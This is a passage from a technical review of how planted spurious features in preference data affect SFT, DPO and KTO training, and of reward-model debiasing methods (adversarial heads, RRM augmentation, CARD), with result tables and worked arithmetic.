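Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs changed a reward model's format preference, which then carried over to language models. Developers can also train a language model directly on preference data, in which case the effect of a planted feature may depend on the training method. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on the same planted patterns in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*.

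Researchers at the data company Scale AI planted nine patterns: two in mathematics problems, four in questions about a document, and three in writing tasks with constraints. Each pattern affected 10% of the training data for some models and 90% for others. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, producing 162 models, one for each combination of pattern, percentage, model size and training method. They measured how often each model's own answers were correct.

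### What each method learns from a pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the preferred response and never uses the rejected one. Its loss is −log π(A|x), where A is the preferred response to prompt x. DPO compares the preferred and rejected responses.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. They based it on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and equal weight on both labels, the losses are

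desirable response: 1 − σ(β(r − z₀))

undesirable response: 1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference model on average. The KTO loss is nearly flat when r is far from z₀, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the model have little effect on training. To use preference data, KTO splits each pair into two separate examples.

KTO and DPO begin to diverge only as the model moves away from the reference model. Before the first update the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are both zero, and KTO pushes desirable responses up and undesirable ones down with equal force. Summed over the two responses in a pair, these pushes have the same direction as DPO's first step.

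If the same needless phrase appears in both the preferred and the rejected response, its effects largely cancel under DPO and KTO, but SFT still teaches the model to write it. The strength of a correlation depends on the rejected responses too, so it matters for DPO and KTO but not for SFT. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this cancellation in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In a representative pair, more than 90% of the entries in DPO's gradient vector were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT.

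### Needless tokens and narrow ranges

In one kind of pattern, which Shuieh and colleagues call feature ambiguity, every affected preferred response contains something the task does not require, such as a particular word or a date, and the rejected response lacks it.

The planted date is one such pattern. Its prevalence is 0.1 in one dataset and 0.9 in the other, but its strength is 1 in both, so neither dataset contains a counterexample pair.

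In Moya and colleagues' linear theory, the date's average excess in preferred answers is 0.1 or 0.9, so its weight grows nine times faster at the higher level in the first steps of DPO. With unlimited training, the weight has no upper limit at either level. Under SFT, by contrast, a model that imitated its training data perfectly would put a date in 10% or 90% of its answers, the same rate as in the data.

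The date is sometimes needed, though. In a sample pair from the paper's appendix, the question is when the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez made his world championship debut. The preferred answer gives the date, 13 April 2008, and the rejected answer is a sentence about his podium record without a date. A preference for dates is partly correct for "when" questions, so this pattern tests reliance on an irrelevant feature less cleanly than a fixed phrase would.

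The other kind of pattern is distributional narrowness, in which the correct answers come from a restricted range. The sample is a word problem about baseball cards whose answer is 20, with an added instruction to divide by 20, which makes the final answer 1. The preferred response completes the division, while the rejected one stops just before it. The preferred response contains nothing superfluous, and a wrong answer could also fall within the range. The strength of this pattern depends on how often rejected answers fall outside the range, so the 10% and 90% levels do not determine it.

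Narrow patterns like these also arise without being planted. Murray, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary post-training datasets contain narrow phrasings across diverse problems, and that models learn them. One result is that a model rejects true facts when they appear in a particular question format.

### Results by task

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then in 90%. The pattern names are the researchers' own.

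| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: restricted answer range | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Mathematics: word inclusion | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Documents: word inclusion | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: omission | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
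| Documents: late spurious | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Instructions: tiny constraints | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Instructions: max words vs all ends | 0% → 0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Instructions: not in vs all ends | 0% → 0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

Omission did by far the most damage. SFT lost 35.7 points on average, and the largest model lost the most, falling from 47.2% to 7.0%. KTO lost 10.7 points, mainly because the 8B model fell from 29.7% to 6.9%, while the 70B model lost only 2.9 points. DPO lost 2.5 points.

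The document questions come from *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), in which one crowd worker asked questions about a Wikipedia section that only a second worker could read. The second worker answered with an excerpt or marked the question as unanswerable, and 20.1% of the test questions were marked unanswerable. A model that always withheld answers would score about 20% on a test with that mix. The SFT models scored lower, so if the omission pattern taught them to withhold answers, the test probably contained fewer unanswerable questions, or the models also gave wrong answers.

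The results for two of the instruction patterns are almost uninformative. One sample prompt requires coherent text with sentences of at most 12 words, each ending with "upon". SFT models scored zero on both patterns at both levels, so extra planting could not lower their accuracy. DPO's 11.9% and 13.3% came almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0% and 31.7%, while the larger two never exceeded 8.3%.

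Elsewhere, planting the pattern in more of the data often made no difference or was followed by higher accuracy. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 27 combinations of pattern and method, fell in 12 and stayed at zero in two. Most of the changes are too small to interpret. The mathematics scores for individual models are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems, and a score near 80% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Each combination also had only one training run, so the results do not show how much accuracy varies between identical runs.

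SFT's gain of 10.5 points on the restricted answer range is too large for that explanation, and all three model sizes improved. If the test problems also had the added division, the models trained at the 90% level would have had nine times as many examples of that step as those trained at the 10% level. A pattern that makes training data more like the test can improve accuracy even if it is spurious elsewhere.

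The apparent difference in average robustness between the three methods comes from a single pattern, omission. Across the other eight, each method loses about a third of a point on average, although SFT's average combines large gains and losses that offset each other.

### Differences that existed at 10%

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in mathematics and that SFT maintains stronger performance in complex tasks that rely on context. Both conclusions fit the accuracy levels, but the changes between 10% and 90% suggest the opposite. In mathematics, SFT gained more than DPO or KTO. In document questions, it had the two largest losses in the experiment. DPO and KTO already led by more than 20 points in mathematics at 10%, and SFT already led in document questions, so these gaps don't show how the methods respond to more planting.

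The results don't include each model's accuracy before training. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) reports 76.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In Shuieh and colleagues' mathematics tests, the 8B model scored 79–80% after DPO, 75–82% after KTO and 51–63% after SFT. If it started near 77%, DPO and KTO left its accuracy about the same, and SFT reduced it by 14 to 26 points. The added division makes this comparison rough, but the SFT deficit is large.

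Fine-tuning can lower a model's accuracy even when the data has no planted pattern. *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that fine-tuning on the outputs of stronger models still lowered the capabilities of Qwen models. The SFT models in the planted-pattern experiment may have lost accuracy because they imitated solutions unlike their own.

The training settings also differed:

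| Setting | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000003 | 0.000005 |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 | 512 |

SFT had nearly seven times DPO's learning rate and three times as many passes, so its learning rate summed over all updates was 20 times as large. With 10,000 pairs and a batch size of 512, DPO would make only about 20 updates. KTO's batch size was four times the largest that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, which further limited the number of updates.

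The results look like those of lightly trained models. DPO averaged between 30.1% and 31.1% on document questions for every pattern and frequency except omission at 90%. DPO and KTO were within 1.5 points of each other in seven of the eight document settings, as their shared first step would produce if neither moved far from the starting model. By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K with a different model trained on UltraFeedback. A method that barely changes a model will also barely teach it a shortcut, so DPO's stability here may not last through longer training.

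Other experiments give conflicting results on which method suits which task. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models to follow a supplied text when it conflicted with what they already knew, and DPO produced larger gains than SFT. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), where models filled gaps in computer code, SFT matched or beat the best alternative and DPO collapsed. The paper attributes this partly to the task requiring models to stop at the right point, since DPO can favour any completion that differs from the rejected one, even one that is too long. QuAC answers are short excerpts averaging about 15 tokens, so SFT's lead on document questions may also reflect better control of length.

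DPO is not generally immune to spurious features either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies preference data in which one model wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one. It attributes DPO's poor results on this data to systematic differences between the two models other than the intended preference.

### Accuracy and use of the planted feature

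Accuracy does not show whether a model learned the date pattern, because a correct answer with an unnecessary date is still correct. SFT accuracy on this pattern rose from 39.9% to 42.3%, but a model could have achieved this while adding a date to nine answers in ten. Counting the dates in the generated answers at each level would show whether the models had learned the pattern. For the DPO and KTO models, the researchers could also have used the implicit reward to score pairs in which only the rejected answer had a date.

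*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, another LessWrong post, describes a test that separates the planted feature from the intended one. A language model was fine-tuned to distinguish code from prose, with all the code in Spanish and all the prose in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified by language.

Neither level can serve as a baseline, because both include the planted pattern. Planted pairs making up less than 1% of the data shifted Zhang and colleagues' reward model towards lists, so models trained at the 10% level may already have learned the pattern. If accuracy is the same at 10% and 90%, the pattern may have had no effect at either level or its full effect at both. A comparison with models trained on data without the pattern would distinguish these cases.

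Testing more levels of the same kind would still not locate a switch point, because they would change prevalence while strength stayed at 1. To vary strength, experimenters would have to plant the date in some of the rejected answers as well. For SFT, the only effect of raising strength from 0.5 to 1, with prevalence fixed at 0.9, would be to raise the share of preferred answers with a date from 45% to 90%.

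## Adversarial debiasing as prompt type and rater objective become perfectly correlated

The planted dates had no counterexamples at either level. In their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead removed counterexamples in steps until none remained, and tested a debiasing method at each step. The method raised accuracy at every correlation up to 0.9, but not at 1.

Raters in this experiment judge responses by one of two objectives, helpfulness or harmlessness. Prompts are either ordinary requests or dangerous ones meant to provoke harmful answers. An example is matched if it pairs an ordinary request with the helpfulness objective or a dangerous one with the harmlessness objective, and mismatched otherwise. Here ρ is the share of matched examples, which runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, whereas in the UltraFeedback experiment it is a correlation coefficient. If both objectives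 are equally common, the corresponding coefficient is 2ρ − 1, so ρ = 0.9 means a coefficient of 0.8.

### Where the mismatched examples come from

The data come from HH-RLHF, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a paper on preference data from raters with different goals, found that most prompts in the helpfulness part are harmless questions or requests for assistance, while most in the harmlessness part are meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on both parts learned to recognise the type of prompt and apply the objective that usually went with it. The original HH-RLHF is therefore close to ρ = 1.

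To break this link, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs for the opposite objective. One of the paper's test prompts, which asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, shows how the two objectives can conflict. A rater judging harmlessness would choose the response that refuses, while a rater judging helpfulness would probably choose the one that begins the article.

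Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 examples from these relabelled data. The number of mismatched examples falls from 15,000 at ρ = 0.5 to 3,000 at 0.9 and zero at 1.0. They trained each model with five random seeds at each setting.

### A shortcut in the prompt

The shortcut is the type of prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so any fixed amount that the prompt type adds to their scores cancels. The prompt type can therefore affect the comparison only by changing which properties of a response raise its score. A model that follows the shortcut scores responses to dangerous requests for harmlessness and all other responses for helpfulness, regardless of what the rater was judging.

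Only some of the mismatched examples are counterexamples to the shortcut. When the more helpful response is also the more harmless one, a model that applies the wrong objective still ranks the pair correctly. If the objectives disagree on half of the pairs, only 1,500 of the 3,000 mismatched examples at ρ = 0.9 are counterexamples.

How an ideal learner should treat the prompt type depends on whether it knows the rater's objective. If it doesn't, and helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses, the label agrees with the prompt's usual objective with probability ρ. The log-odds of agreement are then ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the same as the ideal weight of a planted phrase with strength ρ. When ρ is above 0.5, the learner's best guess is therefore the response that the prompt's usual objective favours.

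The shortcut offers no such advantage to a learner that receives the objective as an input. Given the objective, the prompt and both responses, the probability of each label is the same at every ρ, so with unlimited data the best model is the same at every ρ below 1. A high correlation hurts this learner only by making some combinations of prompt and objective rare, which reduces overlap.

### The three reward models

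The base model uses one network with a single score output for both objectives, so what it learns about scoring helpfulness can also change how it scores harmlessness.

The multihead model has a shared encoder, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, followed by two output layers called heads. One head scores helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Each example trains the encoder and only the head for its rater's objective c, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss (here called the preference loss) on that head's scores.

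The adversarial model adds a classifier, the adversary, that tries to predict the rater's objective from z. Its loss is −log P(c | z), which is ln 2, or 0.69, when it can only guess between two equally common objectives. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes z for the two responses.
2. The head for the rater's objective scores them, which gives the preference loss.
3. The adversary predicts the objective, which gives the adversary's loss.
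4. The adversary's weights change to make its predictions better, while the encoder's weights change to make them worse and to reduce the preference loss.

The encoder and heads therefore minimise

preference loss − λ × adversary's loss

while the adversary minimises its own loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set λ to 1.0.

A gradient reversal layer lets the encoder and adversary train in a single pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer to help a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes z forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, which pushes the encoder away from changes that would help the adversary. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the aim as features that are useful for the task but do not reveal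 which kind of data they came from.

The reward model's z should describe how helpful and how harmless a response is without revealing the type of prompt. Otherwise, the helpfulness head can learn one rule for ordinary requests and a separate, poorly trained rule for dangerous ones. When z doesn't reveal the type, the head has to use the same rule for both, so what it learns from the many ordinary requests can carry over to the few dangerous ones.

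### Accuracy on mismatched examples

Mismatched test examples work like a reversed test set, because a model that follows the prompt type applies the wrong objective to every one of them.

| ρ | Mismatched training examples | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
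| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The base model's accuracy falls by 5.1 points over the whole sweep, and by no more than 1.7 in any single step. The adversarial model's accuracy falls by only 2.4 points between ρ = 0.5 and 0.8, another 2.4 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 5.4 in the last step, which is more than half of its total loss. At ρ = 0.8, the adversarial model is still more accurate than the base model is with no correlation.

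Applying the wrong objective gives roughly random answers, so none of the models falls far below 50%. A model that followed a planted phrase would fall that far on reversed pairs, because its answers would be consistently wrong. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time. The useful range in this sweep therefore runs from about 50% to the best observed accuracy of 63.7%, and a gain of four points is a large part of that range.

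### The heads and the adversary

The debiasing gain over the base model comes from the separate heads and the adversary. Comparing the multihead model with the base model measures the effect of the heads, and comparing the adversarial model with the multihead model measures the effect of the adversary.

| ρ | Gain from separate heads | Gain from the adversary | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
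| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 |

The total gain is already 3.7 points at ρ = 0.5, where prompt type and rater objective are uncorrelated. Most of that gain comes from giving each objective its own head, which is a better design for two objectives with or without a shortcut. The total stays fairly steady up to ρ = 0.8 only because the adversary's contribution grows as the heads' contribution shrinks.

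The heads become less useful as ρ rises because each one sees fewer prompts of the less common type. If the objectives are equally common, the helpfulness head trains on 7,500 dangerous requests at ρ = 0.5 but only 1,500 at 0.9. The adversary, in contrast, puts more pressure on the encoder to hide the prompt type as ρ rises, because knowing the type could lower the adversary's loss by 0.08 at ρ = 0.7, 0.37 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 1.0. At 0.5, knowing the type would not lower the loss, so the adversary's 0.8 points there must come from chance or from a general effect of the extra training signal.

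The adversary's effect can also be measured by how many mismatched examples it replaces. With 3,000 mismatched examples, the adversarial model scores 58.9%, slightly more than the multihead model scores with 6,000. With 6,000, it does about as well as the multihead model would with 10,000, estimated by interpolating between the measured settings. At ρ = 0.9, then, the adversary helps about as much as doubling the number of mismatched examples. This comparison doesn't apply at ρ = 1, where there are no mismatched examples.

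### Why the gain disappears at 1.0

When every training example is matched, the rater's objective and the prompt type are the same variable. A model that chooses its criterion by the objective makes the same predictions on all 30,000 examples as one that chooses it by the prompt type. Both models therefore have the same preference loss, so minimising that loss cannot select the correct one.

The adversary can't separate them either, because the encoder can follow the shortcut of using the prompt type to choose the criterion without encoding the type in its output, z. Suppose z is a single number that measures a response's helpfulness if the prompt is ordinary and its harmlessness if the prompt is dangerous. If z has the same distribution in both cases, the adversary can't predict which objective applies any better than by guessing. Both heads can rank responses by z, and at ρ = 1 they will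 rank the training pairs as well as the intended model would.

The intended encoder would instead put both helpfulness and harmlessness into z for every response and let the heads select between them. It can hide the prompt type as well as the single-number encoder can, but it achieves a lower loss only on mismatched examples where the objectives disagree. At ρ = 0.9 there are up to 3,000 such examples, and adversarial training uses them effectively. At ρ = 1.0 there are none, so the training data do not favor the intended encoder.

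Gradient reversal was designed for a similar problem, domain adaptation, where data from the new domain often has no labels. The method assumes that the same rule will apply to both domains once their features look alike. At ρ = 1, the helpfulness head has no labels for dangerous requests, and the harmlessness head has none for ordinary requests. Making the features look alike helps only if the encoder aligns helpfulness in one type of prompt with helpfulness in the other. It can just as easily align helpfulness with harmlessness, because both predict the labels.

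The adversary may also remove useful information. Refusals are probably more common in responses to dangerous requests, so they help to reveal the objective, but they also matter for judging harmlessness. With λ = 1.0, training strongly pushes the encoder to remove such features. If both losses are averages per example, revealing the prompt type at ρ = 0.9 raises the encoder's loss by 0.37. A model that predicted every label with 64% confidence, and was right 64% of the time, would lower its preference loss by only about 0.04 compared with guessing. The encoder could therefore lose a lot of preference information in order to hide the prompt type.

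Related failures occur in text classifiers. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a classifier to detect an unwanted concept and then remove whatever it detects. They proved that such a classifier can use features needed for the main task even when the concept's own features are enough to detect the concept perfectly. It uses them because they increase its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples.

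In one of their illustrations, a model has to predict a person's profession without using gender. Two representations reduce the adversary to 50% accuracy on gender while allowing 100% accuracy on profession. Training produces the one that still uses gender, because it separates the professions by a larger margin. A model may therefore still use a concept even when the adversary can only guess at it. In most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did.

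Kumar and colleagues also varied the correlation between the concept and the main label, most fully for null-space projection. This is a different method that, after the main model has been trained, deletes the directions a concept classifier uses. As the correlation rose, the projection removed more of the features the task needed, until the main-task classifier did no better than chance. Their proofs do not transfer directly to preference pairs, in which neither objective makes response A more likely to win than response B. But the practical difficulty is the same, because the features that reveal the objective overlap with those needed to judge the responses.

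At ρ = 1, the adversarial model scores 1.4 points lower than the base model, a small difference that could be due to chance with only five runs. This is weak evidence that debiasing does harm there, but the argument does predict the lack of a gain. Separate heads could still cause a slight loss, because the base model's single output may learn general qualities that help with both objectives, such as coherence, while each head specialises in prompts unlike those in the test.

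### Settings between 0.9 and 1.0

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested nothing between 0.9 and 1.0, so the sweep does not show where in that range the gain disappears. The number of mismatched examples falls from 3,000 at 0.9 to zero at 1.0, and would be 1,500 at 0.95, 300 at 0.99 and 30 at 0.999. The adversarial model might keep most of its advantage until only a few hundred mismatched examples remain, or lose it well before that.

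The doubling estimate suggests that debiasing would lose much of its benefit before the correlation became perfect. If the estimate still held at 0.95, the adversarial model would do about as well with 1,500 mismatched examples as the multihead model did with 3,000, or 56.3%. The base model would probably score between 54.9% and 55.9%, so the total gain would already be down to about one point. However, the adversary made up for a larger number of mismatched examples, relative to the number available, as they became scarcer, so this estimate may be too low. Tests at 0.95 and 0.99 would settle the question and show how many new mismatched pairs a developer would have to collect before debiasing became useful.

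Using λ = 1.0 throughout adds to the uncertainty, because that weight may be too small at ρ = 0.6, where the adversary has little to detect, and too large at ρ = 0.95. Choosing a better weight requires validation data that reveal the shortcut, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's validation sets had the same ρ as their training sets. At ρ = 0.9, only one validation example in ten was mismatched, and at ρ = 1.0 none was. Choosing λ or a stopping point by overall validation accuracy can therefore favor a model that relies on the shortcut, just as a matched test set can.

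### Low accuracies and two sources of labels

The best result in the sweep, 63.7%, is modest compared with the 72.6% that *Distributional Preference Learning* reports on human helpfulness labels for a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on such labels. Noise in the relabelled data explains part of the difference. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 label pairs for the same objective as the original raters, it agreed with the raters only 63% of the time. The researchers describe this as similar to the agreement between human annotators and the dataset's own researchers.

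If the human raters and GPT-3.5 made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75% of the time. A model that always chose the correct answer would then score only about 75% on mismatched examples, and one that exactly reproduced the human raters' choices would score 63%. An accuracy of 63.7% is therefore better than it looks, although this much label noise also makes small differences between models harder to measure.

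In the relabelled dataset, people labelled the matched examples and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore also lowers the share of GPT-3.5 labels in training from half to zero, while the mismatched test examples still have GPT-3.5 labels. If GPT-3.5's labels differ systematically from the human ones, for example by favouring a particular tone, models trained at a high ρ have fewer examples to learn this from. Some of the decline in all three models could come from this change of labeller instead of the shortcut.

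The comparison between models at the same ρ is safer because all three used the same labels. But the adversarial model's gain could still come partly from carrying GPT-3.5's labeling patterns over from one type of prompt to the other. Having GPT-3.5 label the matched examples too would remove this problem.

### When the objective is unknown

Training the multihead and adversarial models requires each rater's objective, both to choose a head and to check the adversary's prediction. At deployment, someone also has to decide which head to use or how to combine the heads' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list the need for known objectives among the method's limitations. The objective is missing from many datasets, and raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone noticing.

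An ordinary reward model trained on such data blends the objectives. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that such a model ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a rule called the Borda count in voting theory. This blending can be harmful. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a reward model trained on both objectives scored the unsafe response higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness alone.

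The paper's own method gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters with different objectives would disagree about the response, so a developer can rank responses by the low end of the range. With one version of the method, this ranking reduced the preference for unsafe responses from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. But the method needs examples in which similar prompts received labels for different objectives. The data has no such examples when the prompt type perfectly predicts the objective, so the researchers relabelled half of the pairs before testing the method.

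Raters could instead give reasons for their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does this for agents that act in an environment, with reasons such as "avoids collisions". It turns each reason into a direction in an embedding space and trains the reward model to score behaviour along that direction, giving less weight to context unrelated to the reason. The paper reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the baselines when conditions changed after training. A written reason could help even at a correlation of 1, because its meaning comes from outside the preference pairs. A label for the rater's objective, such as "helpfulness" or "harmlessness", lacks this advantage if the model uses it only to choose between two heads.

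Yang and colleagues use gradient reversal in the opposite way. Their reward model divides its representation into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. An adversary learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to remove information that helps the prediction from that part. A developer doesn't have to name the objective or know which feature is spurious, but the training signal doesn't identify the spurious feature either. If a phrase always accompanies the preferred response, it predicts preferences perfectly, so gradient reversal removes it from the non-causal part while the preference loss favors keeping it in the causal part.

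## Augmentation and latent-variable debiasing tested on planted phrases

Adversarial debiasing stopped helping at a correlation of 1 because the training data no longer contained mismatched examples. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), create counterexamples by pairing responses with prompts they were not written for. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, keep the original pairs but compress each text into hidden variables, separate out those linked to a shortcut, and train the reward model on the rest. They call this method CARD, for "causal reward disentanglement".

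Each feature appeared in training at only one strength and prevalence. The table gives these settings in the terms of the first section.

| Test | Training strength | Training prevalence | What varied at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, opening phrase | 1 | 0.1 | Share of candidate responses with the phrase, 5% to 50% |
| RRM, emoji | 1 | 0.1 | Share of candidate responses with the emoji, 5% to 50% |
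| CARD, agreement phrase | 0.8 | 0.5 | Strength, 0.1 to 0.8 |
| CARD, review topic | 1 | 1 | Strength, 0 to 1 |

The figures for the agreement phrase assume that the two kinds of prompt in that experiment were equally common. Those for the review topic assume that the researchers filtered out every exception.

### Pairs built from other prompts

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, or how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as length, bold text or a fixed opening phrase. The contextual signal affects the preference label, and a reward model should learn that the artifact does not.

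Ordinary preference data may be unable to show this. Suppose the log-odds that people prefer response A are b × Q, where Q is the contextual signal, and that the artifact, F, equals Q in every pair. Then

b × Q = (b − 1) × Q + F

A model that ignores the artifact and a model that gives it a weight of 1 therefore predict the same probabilities, so more pairs of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

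Changing the prompt can, because a response keeps its format but loses its relevance. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt acquires the preferred and rejected responses to two other prompts. Together with its own two responses, each prompt then has six, which form 15 pairs. One of these is the original pair, and the other 14 get labels by rule:

- In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt. That response wins, even if people rejected it in the original pair.
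- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

If the prompt asks for a pancake recipe and the borrowed responses explain car insurance, any pancake recipe ranks above any explanation of insurance. Two explanations of insurance tie, even if people preferred one of them as an answer to its own prompt. A reward model that still favours the one in bold text must be responding to something other than the request for pancakes. The rule assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually true when a language model wrote it for that prompt.

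### How the extra pairs balance a phrase

Suppose that 10% of the preferred responses in 100 original pairs begin with a planted phrase and no rejected response does. The following counts are arithmetic based on this example, not results from the paper. Each tie counts as half a win for each response.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Phrase on the winner only | Phrase on the loser only |
|---|---|---|---|
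| Original | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| One response belongs to the prompt | 800 | 38 | 38 |
| Neither response belongs | 600 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 1,500 | 77 | 67 |

The strength of the correlation falls from 1 to 77/144, or about 0.53, while prevalence stays close to 0.1. The extra pairs balance because a borrowed response is as likely to have the phrase as the prompt's own response of the same rank. Even if every preferred response had the phrase, the strength would still fall to 0.56. Shuffling doesn't require anyone to identify the phrase beforehand, so it also balances lengths, emojis and artifacts that no one has noticed.

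The phrase's average excess in winning responses falls from 10 percentage points to 0.67. According to Moya and colleagues' account of early training, the phrase would therefore gain one-fifteenth as much weight per step.

Some of the extra pairs affect the phrase's weight more than others. A response about insurance answers a request for pancakes so poorly that a model can rank the pair correctly, with a loss close to zero, while still rewarding the phrase. A tie has no clear winner on relevance, so any preference for the phrase raises the loss. In the two-cue example with a core cue that is right 75% of the time, the phrase's ideal weight is about 0.23 if only the original pairs and the ties affect it, compared with 1.10 for the core cue. Without the extra pairs, the phrase's weight would have no upper limit.

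Liu and colleagues used only some of the 14 extra pairs for training. They first trained an ordinary reward model, used it to score a random half of the extra pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the assigned label. This drops pairs that the ordinary model can already judge by relevance and keeps those where an artifact may have misled it. The final set, including the original data, had 2.4 million examples. The filtering must have shifted the balance from the one in the table, probably toward pairs that count against the phrase.

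### A rule that still follows the phrase

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the combined data removes the arrow from artifact to label. This holds only if the phrase has the same effect in relevant and irrelevant responses. Both responses belong to the prompt only in the original pairs, and whenever the phrase appears in those pairs, it is still in the winning response.

A reward model could therefore add points for the phrase only when the response fits the prompt. It would rank relevant responses above irrelevant ones, score two irrelevant responses equally, and still choose the response with the phrase in an ordinary comparison. This rule agrees with every label in the augmented data, and it has a lower loss than ignoring the phrase because it predicts the original one-sided pairs without error. The reward models in the paper could learn this rule, since they take the prompt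 and both responses together as input when predicting which response wins.

A network may still learn the simpler rule first, especially in a single pass through the data. Only an experiment can show whether the extra pairs remove the phrase's influence at a strength of 1, because that depends on how the particular model generalises.

### The opening-phrase experiment

Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to preferred responses with 10% probability and never to rejected ones. They trained an ordinary reward model on this data and an RRM on the augmented version, both starting from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model from Google. Gemma-2-9b-it then wrote 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. The researchers added the phrase to each response with 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% probability and selected the response that each reward model scored highest.

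When the phrase is inserted into N candidate responses at rate p, a reward model that ignores it should choose a response containing it with probability of about p. A model that always prefers the phrase will choose such a response whenever at least one candidate has it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Responses given the phrase | Chosen by a model that ignores it | Always preferred, best of 8 | Always preferred, best of 64 |
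|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

These limits are calculated rather than measured. Liu and colleagues show the measured shares in charts, without giving percentages in the text, and conclude that selection with RRM was more robust to the inserted phrase than selection with the ordinary model. They reached the same conclusion in a second experiment, which put 10% of preferred responses in bold text, added an emoji with probability 0.1, and then inserted the emoji into candidate responses.

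The effect of a reward model's preference for the phrase depends on the number of candidate responses, N. If candidate scores are normally distributed, the phrase adds one standard deviation, and it is inserted into 5% of responses, then the selected response contains it about 14% of the time when N is 8 and 29% when N is 64. A modest bias can therefore have a large effect when N is large, and results at different N are comparable only after adjusting for this.

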